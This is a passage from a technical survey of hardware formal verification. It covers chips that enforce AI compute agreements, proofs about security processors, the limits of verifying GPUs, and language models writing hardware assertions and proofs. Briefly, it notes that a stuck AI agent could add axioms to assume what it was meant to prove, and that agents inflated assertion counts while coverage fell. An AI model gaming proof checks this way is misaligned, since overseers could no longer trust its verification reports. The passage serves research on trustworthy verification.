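The check on updates is another good candidate for proof. A guarantee processor would accept new rules only if at least k of n named parties had signed them. Petrie and Aarne give a short function that counts the valid signatures from different authorised parties, and an engineer could prove that it never accepts an update with fewer than k. But it would also accept an old update with a known security flaw, because the old signatures are still valid, and a proof about signatures alone would not reveal this. The processor therefore also needs rollback protection, which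 refuses any update with a version number lower than the one stored in secure memory.

### Proofs for OpenTitan and Caliptra

In their 2025 overview, Petrie and colleagues recommend developing an open-source guarantee processor, perhaps by extending OpenTitan or Caliptra. Both are open designs for a root of trust, a small security circuit that protects a device's keys and checks its firmware at start-up. Neither appears to have a published proof that covers the whole design. The overview cites a 2023 paper on verifying OpenTitan's security, but only the specification for Caliptra.

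The strongest evidence that such a proof is feasible comes from CHERIoT-Ibex, Microsoft's extension of Ibex, the 32-bit core that serves as OpenTitan's main processor. The extension adds fine-grained memory protection. Melham (2024), in *End to End Formal Verification of the CHERIoT-ibex Processor*, describes an Oxford project to verify the processor's RTL against a complete specification of its instruction set. He emphasises that such processors are simple enough for full proofs, rather than bounded ones that cover only a limited number of clock cycles. According to Design & Reuse's *Groundbreaking Formal Verification Further Enhances the Quality of CHERIoT-Ibex*, researchers at Oxford, Cambridge and elsewhere have developed a proof and worked with Microsoft to add it to the processor's public source files.

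This result doesn't carry over automatically to OpenTitan, because Microsoft changed the core. OpenTitan also has encryption circuits, memory and start-up code outside the core, and errors in any of these could expose a key. But the work on CHERIoT-Ibex suggests that a proof for the control core of a guarantee processor is quite feasible. Proving the fast arithmetic needed to recheck an accelerator's results would be a larger task.

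### When the designer is the adversary

States that join an agreement may help design or manufacture the hardware that enforces it, and one of them might add a subtle weakness to exploit later. Aarne and Petrie point to speculation that the NSA deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG.

The interlock gives some protection against an untrusted accelerator designer, because a malicious accelerator still can't send out results without permission. But someone could divert accelerators before a factory adds the guarantee processors. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues suggested cryptographically pairing each accelerator with one guarantee processor so that the accelerator can't run without it. The circuit that enforces the pairing would have to be inside the accelerator, which would still require trusting the accelerator's designer to build it properly.

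An untrusted designer of the guarantee processor is a more serious problem, and a proof would be especially useful here. If a backdoor made the processor violate its specification, the proof would fail. But a backdoor could also use behavior that the specification doesn't cover. For example, Petrie and Aarne describe an interlock whose components affect each other electrically in a way an attacker could exploit.

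For this reason, Aarne and Petrie propose that rival states design the physical defences together and justify every choice, so that an unjustified choice would attract suspicion. Each bloc could also build the enclosures for the other's chips, because each would want an enclosure that the other can't open. Aarne and Petrie don't recommend this for guarantee processors, since a bloc could deliberately build in a flaw and use it to restrict its rival's chips.

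### How strong the enclosure has to be

The enclosure is probably weaker than the logic inside it. Aarne and Petrie say hardware security is a less established science than cryptography. Manufacturers also often keep the details of their defences secret, so outsiders struggle to assess them. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues were unsure whether states could defeat the best enclosures. A year later, Petrie and Aarne thought states probably could, although the cost per device was hard to estimate.

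Petrie and Aarne reply that flexHEG only has to make cheating not worthwhile. A state that can open one enclosure in a laboratory may not be able to open 100,000 without anyone noticing. This is a good reply for secret violations of a limit on large training runs, but it is less convincing when one device is enough to steal a model, or when a state openly abandons an agreement and assigns thousands of experts to defeating the protections.

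They compare flexHEG to the Biological Weapons Convention, and say the convention's impromptu inspections made secret violations riskier. This is a poor example, because the convention has no routine inspections and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme while it was a member.

These problems have made the proposal much less ambitious. The 2024 memo called it essential that there be "no technically viable means to bypass the check", even by highly sophisticated tampering, and said this should remove the need for chip registries and human inspections. The 2025 overview calls it "implausible" that anyone could justify so much trust in a device before it is widely used. It says early versions will need occasional inspections in practice, and inspectors need a registry to know who has each chip and where it is. Aarne and Petrie also want to track the supply chain and expect intelligence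 agencies to search for secret data centres. Much of the remaining trust must therefore be placed in inspectors and their records rather than in the device.

There is still a strong reason to prove the guarantee processor correct. An attacker has to defeat enclosures one at a time, but may be able to exploit an error in the processor's logic on every chip with the same design. Inspectors looking for physical damage might also miss such an attack, because it could leave the enclosures intact.

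### Timetable, prototypes and policy

Petrie and Aarne want flexHEG to be ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, because developers plan to build enormous data centres between 2025 and 2030 and may use them for years afterwards. Hardware built into new accelerators would arrive too late. They estimate that manufacturers would need 1 to 4 years to add it to all leading designs. Using data from the research institute Epoch AI, they estimate that older chips would then remain useful for frontier AI development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The total is

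1 + 2.7 = 3.7 years at the earliest, and 4 + 3.9 = 7.9 years at the latest

If manufacturers started in October 2026, the new chips would replace the old ones between mid-2030 and late 2034. Firmware updates or add-on parts could be ready sooner. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne thought these might take 2 to 4 years if they were easy to integrate, so only the low end of that range would meet the 2027 goal.

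The prototypes they and their colleagues describe fall well short of the full design. A proof of concept under way in 2024 used off-the-shelf components and open-source hardware and software, at less than $5,000 per unit. Its builders did not intend it to meet all the security requirements. The memo expressed hope for compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. A prototype built by April 2025 measured an accelerator's power use from outside, which doesn't require an interlock.

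Petrie and Aarne outline a $10 million to $100 million project to develop a working version for leading accelerators. Their staffing estimates add up to roughly 40 to 90 person-years before integration, including 10 to 40 for designing the guarantee processor. The plan includes security testing by simulated attackers and an audit of the processor's trustworthiness, but no budget for a formal proof.

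Some of the technology may come from companies that want to protect their models from theft. Petrie and colleagues also hoped that American export controls would create demand for it. The AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 would have required extensive security measures at some foreign data centres from 2026, but the Commerce Department said in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress the same month, called for location verification on export-controlled AI chips. A chip could show its approximate location by exchanging signed messages with trusted landmarks. That requires a well-protected key, but not an interlock or a processor that can check what the accelerator computes.

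## Whether GPUs and AI accelerators can be formally verified

The flexHEG design leaves the accelerator unproved and controls what goes in and out of it. That isn't enough for some safety claims. For instance, a proved bound on a neural network's outputs depends on the accelerator's arithmetic, memory and control circuits. As of October 2026, no published proof appears to cover a whole GPU or AI accelerator. Engineers have proved some parts correct and used formal tools to find bugs in others. The multipliers are among the easier parts to verify, and the control logic, memory system and firmware that manage their work are much harder.

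### How the main techniques work

Equivalence checking compares two circuits that should compute the same thing. Suppose a circuit adds three bits, a, b and c. One design produces a carry when at least two of them are 1:

(a and b) or (a and c) or (b and c)

Another design reuses a signal that the adder already has, a xor b, which is 1 when exactly one of a and b is 1:

(a and b) or (c and (a xor b))

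The checking tool uses a SAT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a logical formula, to look for an input on which the two designs differ. Here the designs agree on all eight possible inputs, so they are equivalent. Two 64-bit numbers have 2¹²⁸ possible combinations, too many to try, but the tool can prove that the designs' carries are equal one position at a time.

Multipliers are harder to prove correct, because a fast multiplier adds up its partial results in a different order from the simple one it is checked against, so the two designs have few internal signals that match. Chip companies have worked on such proofs since 1994, when Intel's Pentium was found to divide some numbers incorrectly. The short number formats in AI chips help a little, because an 8-bit multiplier has only 65,536 possible pairs of inputs and engineers can test them all. But a unit that multiplies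 four such pairs and adds the products to a 32-bit total has 96 input bits, or about 8 × 10²⁸ possible inputs. That is too many to test, so the unit needs a proof.

Model checking explores the states that a design can reach over time. Bounded model checking covers every sequence of inputs, but only up to a set number of clock cycles, so it can miss bugs that take longer to appear. *G-QED* (Chattopadhyay, Devarajegowda et al., 2023) gives an example adapted from a bug in a commercial design. A queue has room for 15 entries but signals that it is full one entry too late, so the sixteenth entry overwrites the one before it. If at most one entry can arrive per cycle, a check limited to ten cycles will report no errors because it never reaches the sixteenth entry.

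The k-induction method that Yao and colleagues used has no such limit. Suppose a repaired queue counts its entries, n, and has a register that records at the end of each cycle whether n is 15. The queue accepts a new entry only if the register holds 0, and the property to prove is that n never exceeds 15. Induction from a single cycle fails because it must cover every state in which n is at most 15, including one the queue never reaches, where n is 15 and the register holds 0. One more entry from that state would make n equal 16. Induction from two consecutive cycles (k = 2) succeeds because the first cycle sets the register correctly before the second begins.

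In larger designs, ruling out the unreachable states may take a very large k, or extra facts that an engineer has to find. Each added bit of storage can also double the number of states. G-QED relies on bounded model checking, and in a short presentation of it, Chattopadhyay, Trippel and colleagues call it thorough for designs of half a million gates and for up to about 100 cycles, which last a ten-millionth of a second at 1 GHz.

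Theorem proving by refinement can cover unlimited time and numbers of any length. The engineer proves that everything the design can do is something that a simpler specification allows. Take a multiplier that starts with a total of 0. In each cycle, it adds a to the total if b is odd, then doubles a and halves b, dropping any remainder. It stops when b is 0. For 6 × 5, the registers hold:

| Total | a | b | Total + a × b |
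|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 5 | 30 |
| 6 | 12 | 2 | 30 |
| 6 | 24 | 1 | 30 |
| 30 | 48 | 0 | 30 |

The value in the last column never changes. If an engineer proves that every cycle preserves it, they have proved the multiplier correct for all numbers that fit in its registers. The limiting factor is the human effort of finding a property that every cycle preserves. For a pipelined processor, which works on several instructions at once, that property has to describe every half-finished instruction.

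Instruction-level abstraction supplies the specification that such proofs need. A processor controls an accelerator by reading and writing special memory addresses, and *Instruction-Level Abstraction (ILA)* (2018) treats each of these commands as an instruction. The specification defines when each instruction applies and how it changes the accelerator's visible state. For example, writing 1 to address 12 might replace the vector y with W × x. Engineers then check that the RTL, starting from a matching state, ends with W × x in y, however many cycles it takes.

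Dividing a proof into one piece per command can still leave some very large pieces. *Application-Level Validation of Accelerator Designs Using a Formal Software/Hardware Interface* (Huang, Lyubomirsky and colleagues, 2023) maps 566 operations of a text-generating network to a single command of FlexASR, an accelerator for speech and language. A proof about that command would have to cover all the work the chip does to produce the result.

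### Why transistor count is a poor measure

Nvidia's B200 has 208 billion transistors, or about 50 billion gates at roughly four transistors per simple gate. That is 100,000 times as many gates as G-QED can check thoroughly, but the comparison exaggerates the difficulty because much of the chip is memory and most of its blocks are copies. If all the transistors belonged to the 192 streaming multiprocessors that Petrie and Aarne count in a Blackwell chip, each multiprocessor would have about 1.1 billion, and a proof about one would apply to the rest.

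The arithmetic is even more repetitive. Many accelerators multiply matrices with a grid of identical cells. Each cell stores a weight w, receives a number x and a running total s, and passes on s + w × x. Once an engineer has proved one cell correct, it follows by induction that a column of n cells outputs

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

because each additional cell adds one correct term. The same short proof covers 128 cells or a million, provided the right numbers arrive at the right time.

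The hard part of formally verifying a GPU is accounting for the many orders in which its threads can run. Suppose each thread of a program takes ten steps and the hardware can interleave the threads in any order. Two threads have 184,756 possible orders and three have about 5.6 trillion, while a large GPU keeps many thousands of threads in progress. Most of these orders lead to the same result, but verifiers have to prove that they do for every cache, queue and scheduler the threads share.

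Kunz and Stoffel (2024) argue in *Microarchitectures as Root-of-Trust in Computing Systems* that verifying components one by one can't provide comprehensive security guarantees for large systems, because many vulnerabilities come from how components interact with each other and with firmware. For example, a memory-protection circuit can be correct, but if the firmware gives it the wrong address range, one customer's program can still read another's data. Kunz and Stoffel add that specifying all the security-relevant behaviour of a large design by hand takes a prohibitive amount of work.

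### Bug-hunting in AI accelerators

The largest published results for AI accelerators come from a family of tools that look for bugs without a full specification. The original method, A-QED, checks whether an accelerator always produces the same output for the same input. Many bugs break this rule because they appear only when a queue is full or two operations overlap. A circuit that always computes 2 + 2 as 5 would pass this check, so engineers also check individual outputs and whether every output arrives in time. In one case study from *A-QED Verification of Hardware Accelerators* (2020), the method took one person-day instead of 30.

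A-QED fails on large designs. After 12 hours, it had not finished checking NVDLA, an open-source deep-learning accelerator from Nvidia with about 16 million gates. *Scaling Up Hardware Accelerator Verification using A-QED with Functional Decomposition* (Chattopadhyay, Lonsing and colleagues, 2021) therefore introduces A-QED², which splits an accelerator into parts and checks each part separately. In tests on 109 buggy versions of various designs, A-QED² found every bug that conventional simulation had found. For NVDLA, the work took one person-month instead of nine.

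The team also proved that if the whole accelerator has a bug, checking the parts will reveal it. In practice, the checks covered much less than the theorem requires. The team translated NVDLA by hand from Verilog into ordinary sequential C code, which removed its parallelism and pipelining, so the tool never examined some of the hardest aspects of the real design. They split the large version of NVDLA into 89 parts, of which 46 process several inputs at once and so suit the consistency check. A quick version of the check finished on all 46, but the stronger version, which the guarantee of finding every bug relies on, finished on only 21.

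The paper mentions designs of up to 200 million gates, but the only one that large generates cryptographic keys, and none of its parts were suitable for the consistency check. The largest design that received the check was an image-recognition accelerator with 42 million gates, and only 5 of its 38 parts were suitable.

G-QED extends the method to accelerators whose results depend on earlier commands. If an accelerator multiplies each result by a stored scale factor, the same input will give a different result after the factor changes. G-QED therefore requires the same input to give the same result only when the relevant stored values are also the same. In an industrial test, Chattopadhyay and colleagues applied it to two AI engines of 71,000 gates each that had already passed the company's final verification. They found nine new bugs in 21 person-days, while the company's own process had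 taken 370 person-days. Four of the bugs were inaccuracies in the specification and five were errors in the RTL. One bug appeared only after a particular sequence of 16 commands.

These results are good evidence that ordinary testing leaves bugs in AI hardware, but much weaker evidence that the repaired designs are correct, because a bounded search can miss any bug that takes longer to appear than the search covers. *Foundational Verification of Hardware Against Timing-Channel-Aware Contracts* (Lau, 2026) gives the example of a processor that clears its cache between programs by increasing a counter, and treats a cache entry as valid only if it carries the current count. With a 16-bit counter, the count returns to its old value after 65,536 switches, and old entries become valid again. Tests and bounded searches will probably not run long enough to reveal this bug, but a proof that covers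 unlimited time can't succeed until the designer fixes it.

### What an accelerator should do

A complete proof needs a complete specification, and accelerators often lack one. *Formal Verification Framework for Hardware Accelerator Designs*, by Bhensdadiya, Patel and Jain of Intel, lists imprecise specifications and the wide variety of configurations as major obstacles. A processor's instruction set is usually public and fairly stable because existing programs depend on it, but an accelerator's internal commands can change with every generation, as long as the manufacturer updates its compiler and drivers.

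Instruction-level abstraction shows that people can write such specifications at reasonable length. Huang and colleagues produced them for three deep-learning accelerators:

| Accelerator | Lines of specification | Lines of design | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexASR | 5,600 | 9,300 | 60% |
| HLSCNN | 1,600 | 5,100 | 31% |
| VTA | 2,100 | 6,900 | 30% |

The 3LA project then used the specifications to simulate complete applications. It did not prove that the three designs meet their specifications, although *Generation of Compiler Backends from Formal Models of Hardware* (2024) notes that instruction-level abstraction offers a clear way to prove this.

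The simulations revealed a flaw in HLSCNN's specification, which a proof that the RTL met that specification would have missed. HLSCNN stored a network's weights in an 8-bit format with too narrow a range. On an image-recognition task with ten categories, a network's accuracy fell from 92.40% to 10.35%, about what random guessing would achieve. It recovered to 91.50% after the team changed the specification to use 16-bit weights and adjusted the other number formats. Nobody had run HLSCNN on a full application before. Huang and colleagues surveyed 79 recent papers on deep-learning accelerators and found that only 41% reported such a test on realistic applications.

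### GPU programs, memory and firmware

For GPUs, researchers have mostly verified the software or formalised what the hardware is supposed to do. GPUVerify, a tool developed partly at Imperial College London, checks kernels, the programs that run on a GPU. It looks for data races, in which two threads access the same memory location, at least one of them writes to it, and nothing determines which goes first. A race needs only two threads, so the tool can rule out races among any number of threads by proving that two arbitrary ones can't race. The proof assumes that the GPU executes the kernel correctly.

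Suppose one GPU thread writes the number 100 to memory and then sets a flag to show that the number is ready. On many GPUs, even when the hardware is working correctly, another thread can see the flag but still read the old number, unless the program contains extra synchronisation instructions. A memory model defines which results are possible. Researchers at Nvidia have written a formal memory model for PTX, the company's low-level GPU language. They also produced a machine-checked proof that a scheme for translating synchronisation operations from a C++-like language into PTX is correct. The model gives hardware engineers a precise specification, but the proof doesn't show that any GPU's caches meet it.

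Less is public about tensor cores, the matrix units in Nvidia's GPUs. Outside researchers have tested them with carefully chosen numbers, inferred how they round and add, and turned the findings into formal models. These models can be used in proofs about a program's rounding errors. But because they are based on tests, they may be wrong for untested inputs, and researchers have disagreed about how the same tensor cores round. Nvidia could settle this by publishing an exact specification.

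Nvidia also uses formal methods for firmware. It has written some of the code for its embedded security processors in SPARK, a programming language with tools that can prove, for example, that a program never reads beyond the end of an array. These processors help control which firmware the GPU runs. The proofs apply to the source code, so guarantees about the running firmware also depend on the compiler and the security processor's circuits. The proofs don't cover the matrix units.

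### The largest connected proofs

Research on ordinary processors better shows how far complete proofs can reach. Lau's thesis, completed at MIT in August 2026, includes a machine-checked proof of isolation for a processor with two pipelined RISC-V cores. The claim is that programs on one core can get no information about programs on the other, even from how long operations take, except for a few things the specification allows. Cloud customers who share an accelerator would want a similar guarantee for their data and model weights.

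The specification describes each program as if it ran on its own machine, disconnected from the other. Leaving aside what happens when a core switches programs, the proof has to show that in every clock cycle i,

output(i) = σ(o₁(i), o₂(i))

where o₁ comes from a machine that contains only the first program's secrets, o₂ comes from one with only the second's, and σ combines them by a rule that doesn't depend on the secrets. To meet this specification, the real processor gives the cores fixed turns at using the memory and clears its caches before a core switches to another program. If one core could use a turn that the other had left idle, it could learn from the extra speed that the other was idle.

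The basic design has 2,410 lines, its specification 280 and its modular proof 13,050. Adding caches took three to four weeks and lengthened the design by 440 lines and the proof by 4,700. The proof doesn't show that the processor executes instructions correctly, which was not a goal of that part of the thesis. It relies on an unverified translation between two versions of the hardware language and on the Z3 solver, which checks many of the steps.

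Separately, Lau proves that a single pipelined core follows its instruction set and leaks no secrets through timing beyond what the specification permits. Together, this result and an analysis of cryptographic software give one theorem about the whole system.

The CHERIoT project is trying to connect a processor, an operating system and their security guarantees. CHERI adds capabilities to an instruction set. A capability is a memory address with limits on what a program may access through it. A program with a capability for addresses 1,000 to 1,099 can narrow it to 1,000 to 1,009, but can't widen it again. Vijayaraghavan's November 2025 slides, *Rigorous Hardware-Software Codesign for Secure Compartmentalization on Embedded Devices*, report formal specifications for CHERIoT's instruction set and for how programs should run on it. The operating-system proof was still in progress, as was a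 new pipelined processor, which is separate from CHERIoT-Ibex, the Microsoft design that Melham's project verified. The operating system had known errors in how it turns off interrupts and supported only one core.

Arm's Morello is a much larger CHERI processor, based on a high-performance commercial design. Researchers writing on the Cambridge security blog Light Blue Touchpaper describe their proof that Morello's instruction set never lets a program forge a capability, apart from defined ways of passing control to another part of the system. Arm's 62,000-line specification became 210,000 lines in the Isabelle proof assistant. The main proof took about 24 person-months, after 23 person-months of preparation. It revealed three errors that would have broken the security property, and Arm fixed them before manufacturing the chip.

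But the Morello proof covers the instruction set, not the processor that implements it. The researchers describe verifying the processor as "beyond the current state of the art". They also left out interactions between cores, which an accelerator proof could hardly omit.

| Subject | Size | Result | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large NVDLA (Chattopadhyay and colleagues, A-QED²) | 16 million gates | Bugs found in a sequential translation | 1 person-month |
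| Two AI engines (Chattopadhyay and colleagues, G-QED) | 71,000 gates each | Nine new bugs found | 21 person-days |
| Two cores with caches (Lau) | 2,850 lines of design | Isolation proved for unlimited time | 17,750 lines of proof |
| Morello's instruction set (Light Blue Touchpaper) | 62,000 lines of specification | One security property proved | 24 person-months, plus 23 of preparation |

The sizes in the table aren't directly comparable, but the methods that handle millions of gates search for bugs, while the complete proofs about circuits cover designs of a few thousand lines. Even the larger designs are far smaller than a B200.

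### Could a company verify a whole accelerator?

In 2020, researchers called verifying the complete hardware base for AI an "ambitious goal". It still is, although proofs have since covered caches, two cores and timing leaks. Whether it is feasible to verify an accelerator depends largely on whether engineers design it to be verified.

The regular structure of the arithmetic is a strong reason for optimism about verifying accelerators. A purpose-built accelerator could also leave out much of what makes a modern processor hard to verify, such as predicting which instructions will come next. Compositional proofs let engineers change one part of a design without redoing all the proofs. Lau improved each core's branch predictor in about a day, without changing the specification or the main proof. Adding caches left the proofs for the cores and the security monitor unchanged.

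Design secrecy is an obstacle mainly for outsiders. Nvidia could verify its own designs, but other people would have to trust the company's account of the result or get access to the design files. An open design such as NVDLA avoids this problem, but a company that has spent billions on a faster architecture has little reason to publish it.

Nvidia introduces a new generation of AI chips about once a year, so a proof that takes two years would be finished after the next generation came out. Automation can reduce the delay. The Morello team kept up with weekly changes to Arm's specification while the design was still developing. But they were proving only one property of an instruction set, whereas a new accelerator may have new number formats, a new memory system and new connections between chips. A yearly schedule therefore seems to leave enough time for proofs of blocks that change little,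 but not for a complete new proof each generation.

The missing specifications are a more basic problem. Four of the nine new bugs that G-QED found in the two AI engines were specification errors, and HLSCNN's number format was wrong, so proving its circuits correct would have been of little use until the format was fixed. Engineers can write better specifications, but one for a commercial GPU would have to cover thousands of interacting features, many unrelated to AI safety.

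Finally, accelerators contain analogue circuits, including clock generators and the parts that send data at high speed to memory and other chips. A proof about the RTL has to assume that these circuits work within stated limits. Proofs about ordinary processors need the same assumption, but accelerators move so much data that even rare transmission errors matter.

For these reasons, a complete proof of a current commercial GPU is unrealistic for now. A proof of a simpler accelerator, designed with an open specification and verified block by block, is much more plausible, but it would still require verifying a larger memory system than research teams have so far.

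### A minimal verified matrix engine

A minimal engine could consist of a grid of multiply-and-add cells, a local memory for the numbers in use, a circuit that copies data to and from the main memory, and a small processor to run the firmware. The processor could be one that already has a correctness proof. The firmware would also need a proof, and so would the circuit that prevents the engine from copying data to the wrong addresses.

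The simplest arithmetic to specify is whole-number arithmetic. The order of additions then makes no difference as long as the total fits in its register, which removes the rounding problem in proofs about neural networks. The product of two signed 8-bit numbers is at most 128 × 128 = 16,384, and a signed 32-bit total can hold at most 2,147,483,647. The engine could therefore add up to

2,147,483,647 / 16,384 ≈ 131,071

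products without any risk of overflow. This would suit running a finished network better than training one, which usually needs the wider range of floating-point numbers. HLSCNN's collapse shows that even a finished network can fail if its number format is too narrow.

The engine would not have to be as slow as the verified processors, because it would gain its speed from many simple cells working in parallel. A grid of 128 by 128 cells at 1 GHz, counting each multiplication and addition separately, does

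128 × 128 × 2 × 10⁹ ≈ 3.3 × 10¹³ operations per second

An H100 can do 1.98 × 10¹⁵ on 8-bit numbers, so about 60 such grids would match its top speed on paper.

In practice, the engine would lose speed by waiting for data. A commercial accelerator loads the next block of numbers while it works on the current one, so each block takes as long as the slower of the two tasks. The simplest controller to verify would finish one task before starting the other, which would halve the speed if loading and calculating take equally long. A controller that overlaps them would avoid the loss but would be harder to verify.

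Sharing the memory could reduce performance more. If eight grids take fixed turns, as the cores do in Lau's isolation design, each grid can use the memory only an eighth of the time, even when the others are idle. The designers could allow flexible turns if all the grids belonged to one customer and timing leaks between them didn't matter. They would then have to prove that no request gets lost and no grid waits forever, but not that the grids are isolated.

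The connection to the main memory would still contain analogue circuits. The engine could attach a checksum to each block of data and reject any block whose checksum doesn't match. The proof could then allow for transmission errors and assume only that the checksum catches them. Engineers would have to measure how often the checksum misses an error on the real connection.

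## Language models and automated reasoning in hardware verification

Hardware proofs have so far taken experts a great deal of work. Lau's isolation proof for two cores with caches is 17,750 lines long, and the Morello team spent 47 person-months on one property of an instruction set. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to take over most of this work. By October 2026, language models had written long proofs about processor designs, but there was much less evidence that they could work out what a chip should do.

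A verification project involves five jobs: writing the specification, turning it into precise statements about the design's signals (assertions), finding helper invariants that make the assertions provable, finding the proof, and checking it. A language model can attempt any of these, but its mistakes are much more dangerous in some than in others.

### Why the proof can come from an untrusted source

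As with proof-carrying code, nobody has to trust the language model that writes a proof, because the checker rejects invalid proofs and false helper invariants. But there is no such check on the specification. If a model specifies a limit of 1,000 instead of the intended 100, the checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong limit.

Language-model agents wrote most of the proofs in Lee and Kang's *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026). The agents could change invariants and helper lemmas freely, because these don't appear in the final theorem, but they needed the researchers' approval to change the agreed hardware design or specifications.

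People also have to read the definitions that a theorem uses. When an agent extended an existing model of the RISC-V instruction set, Lee and Kang manually compared about 500 lines of its definitions with the original. Users should also check that a proof adds no axioms of its own, since an agent that gets stuck could otherwise assume what it was supposed to prove.

### A proved assertion can be empty

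Engineers usually write assertions in SystemVerilog, an extension of Verilog. Suppose the gate in front of the motor receives an 8-bit request and copies it into a register called "speed" for the comparison with 100. The designer has mistakenly made the register only six bits wide:

```
logic [5:0] speed;   // the lowest six bits of the request

assert property (@(posedge clk)
  (speed > 100) |-> !send);
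```

The assertion means that at every clock tick, if the speed is above 100, the gate does not send it. But a six-bit register can hold at most 63, so the precondition is never true, and a model checker will prove the assertion whatever the rest of the circuit does. If the operator requests a speed of 200 (11001000 in binary), the register keeps only the last six bits, 001000, which is 8. The request passes the comparison, and the gate sends 200 to the motor.

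Engineers call such an assertion vacuous. A model checker can detect one by searching for a reachable state in which the precondition holds and finding none. *LASA* (2025), a system that uses a language model to write security assertions, discards vacuous ones. Discarding the assertion would be wrong here, since only the bug makes it vacuous.

An assertion can also be too weak without being vacuous. In *FVEval*, Kang, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o for the most important assertion about a small circuit with four states. One of its answers was that the circuit always goes from the third state to one of the other three. The tool proved this, but the assertion leaves out how the circuit's inputs determine which of the three comes next, so a faulty circuit that always went to the wrong one would also satisfy it.

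Model checkers are good at catching assertions that are too strong. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026) gives the example of a design that sets x to y if a is true, and otherwise to z if b is true. A language model might write an assertion that x equals z whenever b is true. This is wrong if a is also true, and a model checker will find the counterexample. If an assertion is too weak, there is no counterexample to find.

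A model given only the design may copy its mistakes. If the circuit mistakenly uses 1,000 as the speed limit, the model can write an assertion with the same limit, which the verification tool then proves.

### What the benchmarks measured

Benchmarks differ in what they count as success. In one FVEval test, the model gets a description and must write an assertion logically equivalent to an expert's. In another, it gets only a design, and any assertion that the tool can prove counts. *AssertionBench* (Pulavarthi, Nandal and colleagues, 2024) also counts any provable assertion. *Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems* (Pinckney, Deng and colleagues, 2025) presents Nvidia's CVDP benchmark, which runs the model's assertions in simulation under a hidden test program.

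In *Saarthi for AGI*, Kumar, Gadde and colleagues (2026) tested a system developed at the chipmaker Infineon. Several language-model agents plan the verification, write assertions, run the tools and repair errors. The paper reports the share of assertions proved and the coverage, which measures how much of the design the assertions check.

| Test | Designs | What counted as success | Best result |
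|---|---|---|---|
| FVEval, from descriptions (Kang and colleagues) | Queues, arbiters, counters and similar units, with 79 assertions | Equivalent to the expert's assertion | 46% |
| FVEval, from designs (Kang and colleagues) | 192 computer-generated pipelines and state machines | Proved in at least one of five attempts | 62% of pipelines, 91% of state machines |
| AssertionBench (Pulavarthi and colleagues) | 100 open-source designs of up to 1,250 lines | Proved | 44% |
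| CVDP, single-turn assertion tasks (Pinckney and colleagues) | 68 problems, averaging about 2,600 tokens of text | Passed the test program | 23% |
| Saarthi with GPT-5, first run (Kumar and colleagues) | Six modules, including a floating-point multiplier and a memory scheduler | Proved | 41% to 89%, depending on the module |

The FVEval and AssertionBench scores come from models available in 2024, and the CVDP scores come from models that have since been replaced. Though outdated, the scores show how much the definition of success matters. In the FVEval test with descriptions, 91% of GPT-4o's assertions compiled, but only 46% matched the expert's meaning. In another 13%, one of the two assertions implied the other. For example, the expert's assertion required that at most one of an arbiter's three signals be on at a time. GPT-4o's assertion ruled out only the case where all three are on,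 so it would miss a circuit that wrongly turned on two.

CVDP also has 30 assertion tasks meant for agents that can run tools. When models had to answer these in a single turn, the best score was 28%. *Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation* (March 2026) still described frontier models' scores on CVDP as relatively low. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) points out that passing the test program doesn't establish that an assertion is formally correct or has the right meaning, so even a higher score would not show that models write correct assertions.

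Formal equivalence is a better standard, and *Automated SVA Generation with LLMs* (2026) uses it for a new set of test problems. But equivalence checking needs a correct assertion to compare with, which benchmark designers have but an engineer verifying a new chip does not.

Saarthi's results illustrate the difficulty. On the first run with GPT-5, coverage ranged from 44% to 81%. With an engineer's feedback, coverage rose from 65% to 93% for the floating-point multiplier and from 44% to 67% for a bus interface. Over five rounds on their own with an automotive component, the agents increased the number of assertions from 59 to 233, but coverage fell from 81% to 73%. The paper's text nevertheless describes this as a steady improvement.

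The memory scheduler had the lowest share of proved assertions in GPT-5's first run, at 41%. Its specification contained only a few lines about the expected states, and Kumar and colleagues blame vague descriptions for assertions that miss the intended behaviour. The percentage doesn't show how many of the failures were the agents' fault, because an assertion can also go unproved when it is correct but the design has a bug, or when the tool runs out of time.

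### Finding helper invariants

Language models are well suited to proposing helper invariants, because a checker can reject the bad guesses. In the earlier queue example, one-cycle induction failed because of a state that the queue never reaches. An engineer could rule that state out by adding the helper invariant that the "full" register holds 1 exactly when there are 15 entries. One-cycle induction then proves this invariant and the original property together.

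*CIll* (2026) describes a harder case, a small pipelined circuit whose property is easy to prove once someone notices that four registers always satisfy

r₁ + r₂ = r₃ + r₄

IC3, a widely used model-checking algorithm, works on individual bits. Each bit of a sum depends on the carries from all the lower bits, so IC3 has to build an equation involving a sum from many small facts about bits. A language model can read the design as arithmetic and propose the whole equation at once.

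*Large Lemma Miners* (2025) tests a language-model system on a circuit that shares a resource between two clients. The property to prove is that if the second client is waiting while the first has its turn, the second gets the next turn. Induction alone fails because the proof must also cover a state that never occurs, in which both clients have a turn at once and the circuit can take both turns away. Proving that the clients never have a turn at the same time rules this state out. Every version of the system that the researchers tried generated helper facts that completed the proof. But the circuit has only five one-bit registers, so the result is little evidence of how the system would perform on large designs.

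*Rtl2lean* (2026) applies language models to theorem proving. A translator turns RTL into definitions for the proof assistant Lean, and a language model proposes lemmas and repairs them using Lean's error messages. Lean verifies that the lemmas follow from the definitions, but it can't verify that the definitions match the RTL, so a translation error could lead to a valid proof about a different circuit.

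### Agents and a multicore processor

Lee and Kang verified a much more realistic design, a RISC-V processor with any number of cores, each of which can execute instructions out of order to save time. They proved that the processor follows an instruction set defined as if each core handled its instructions one at a time. The theorem holds for programs of any length and for different buffer sizes.

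Suppose one core writes 1 to x and then 1 to y, both initially 0, while another reads y and then x. If x and y are different addresses, the second core is allowed to see the new y and the old x, because it may read x first. If they are the same address, it must never see the new value and then the old one, since the value would appear to change from 1 back to 0. A core that reads too early therefore has to detect this and repeat the read. The proof has to show that it always does, whatever the other cores do.

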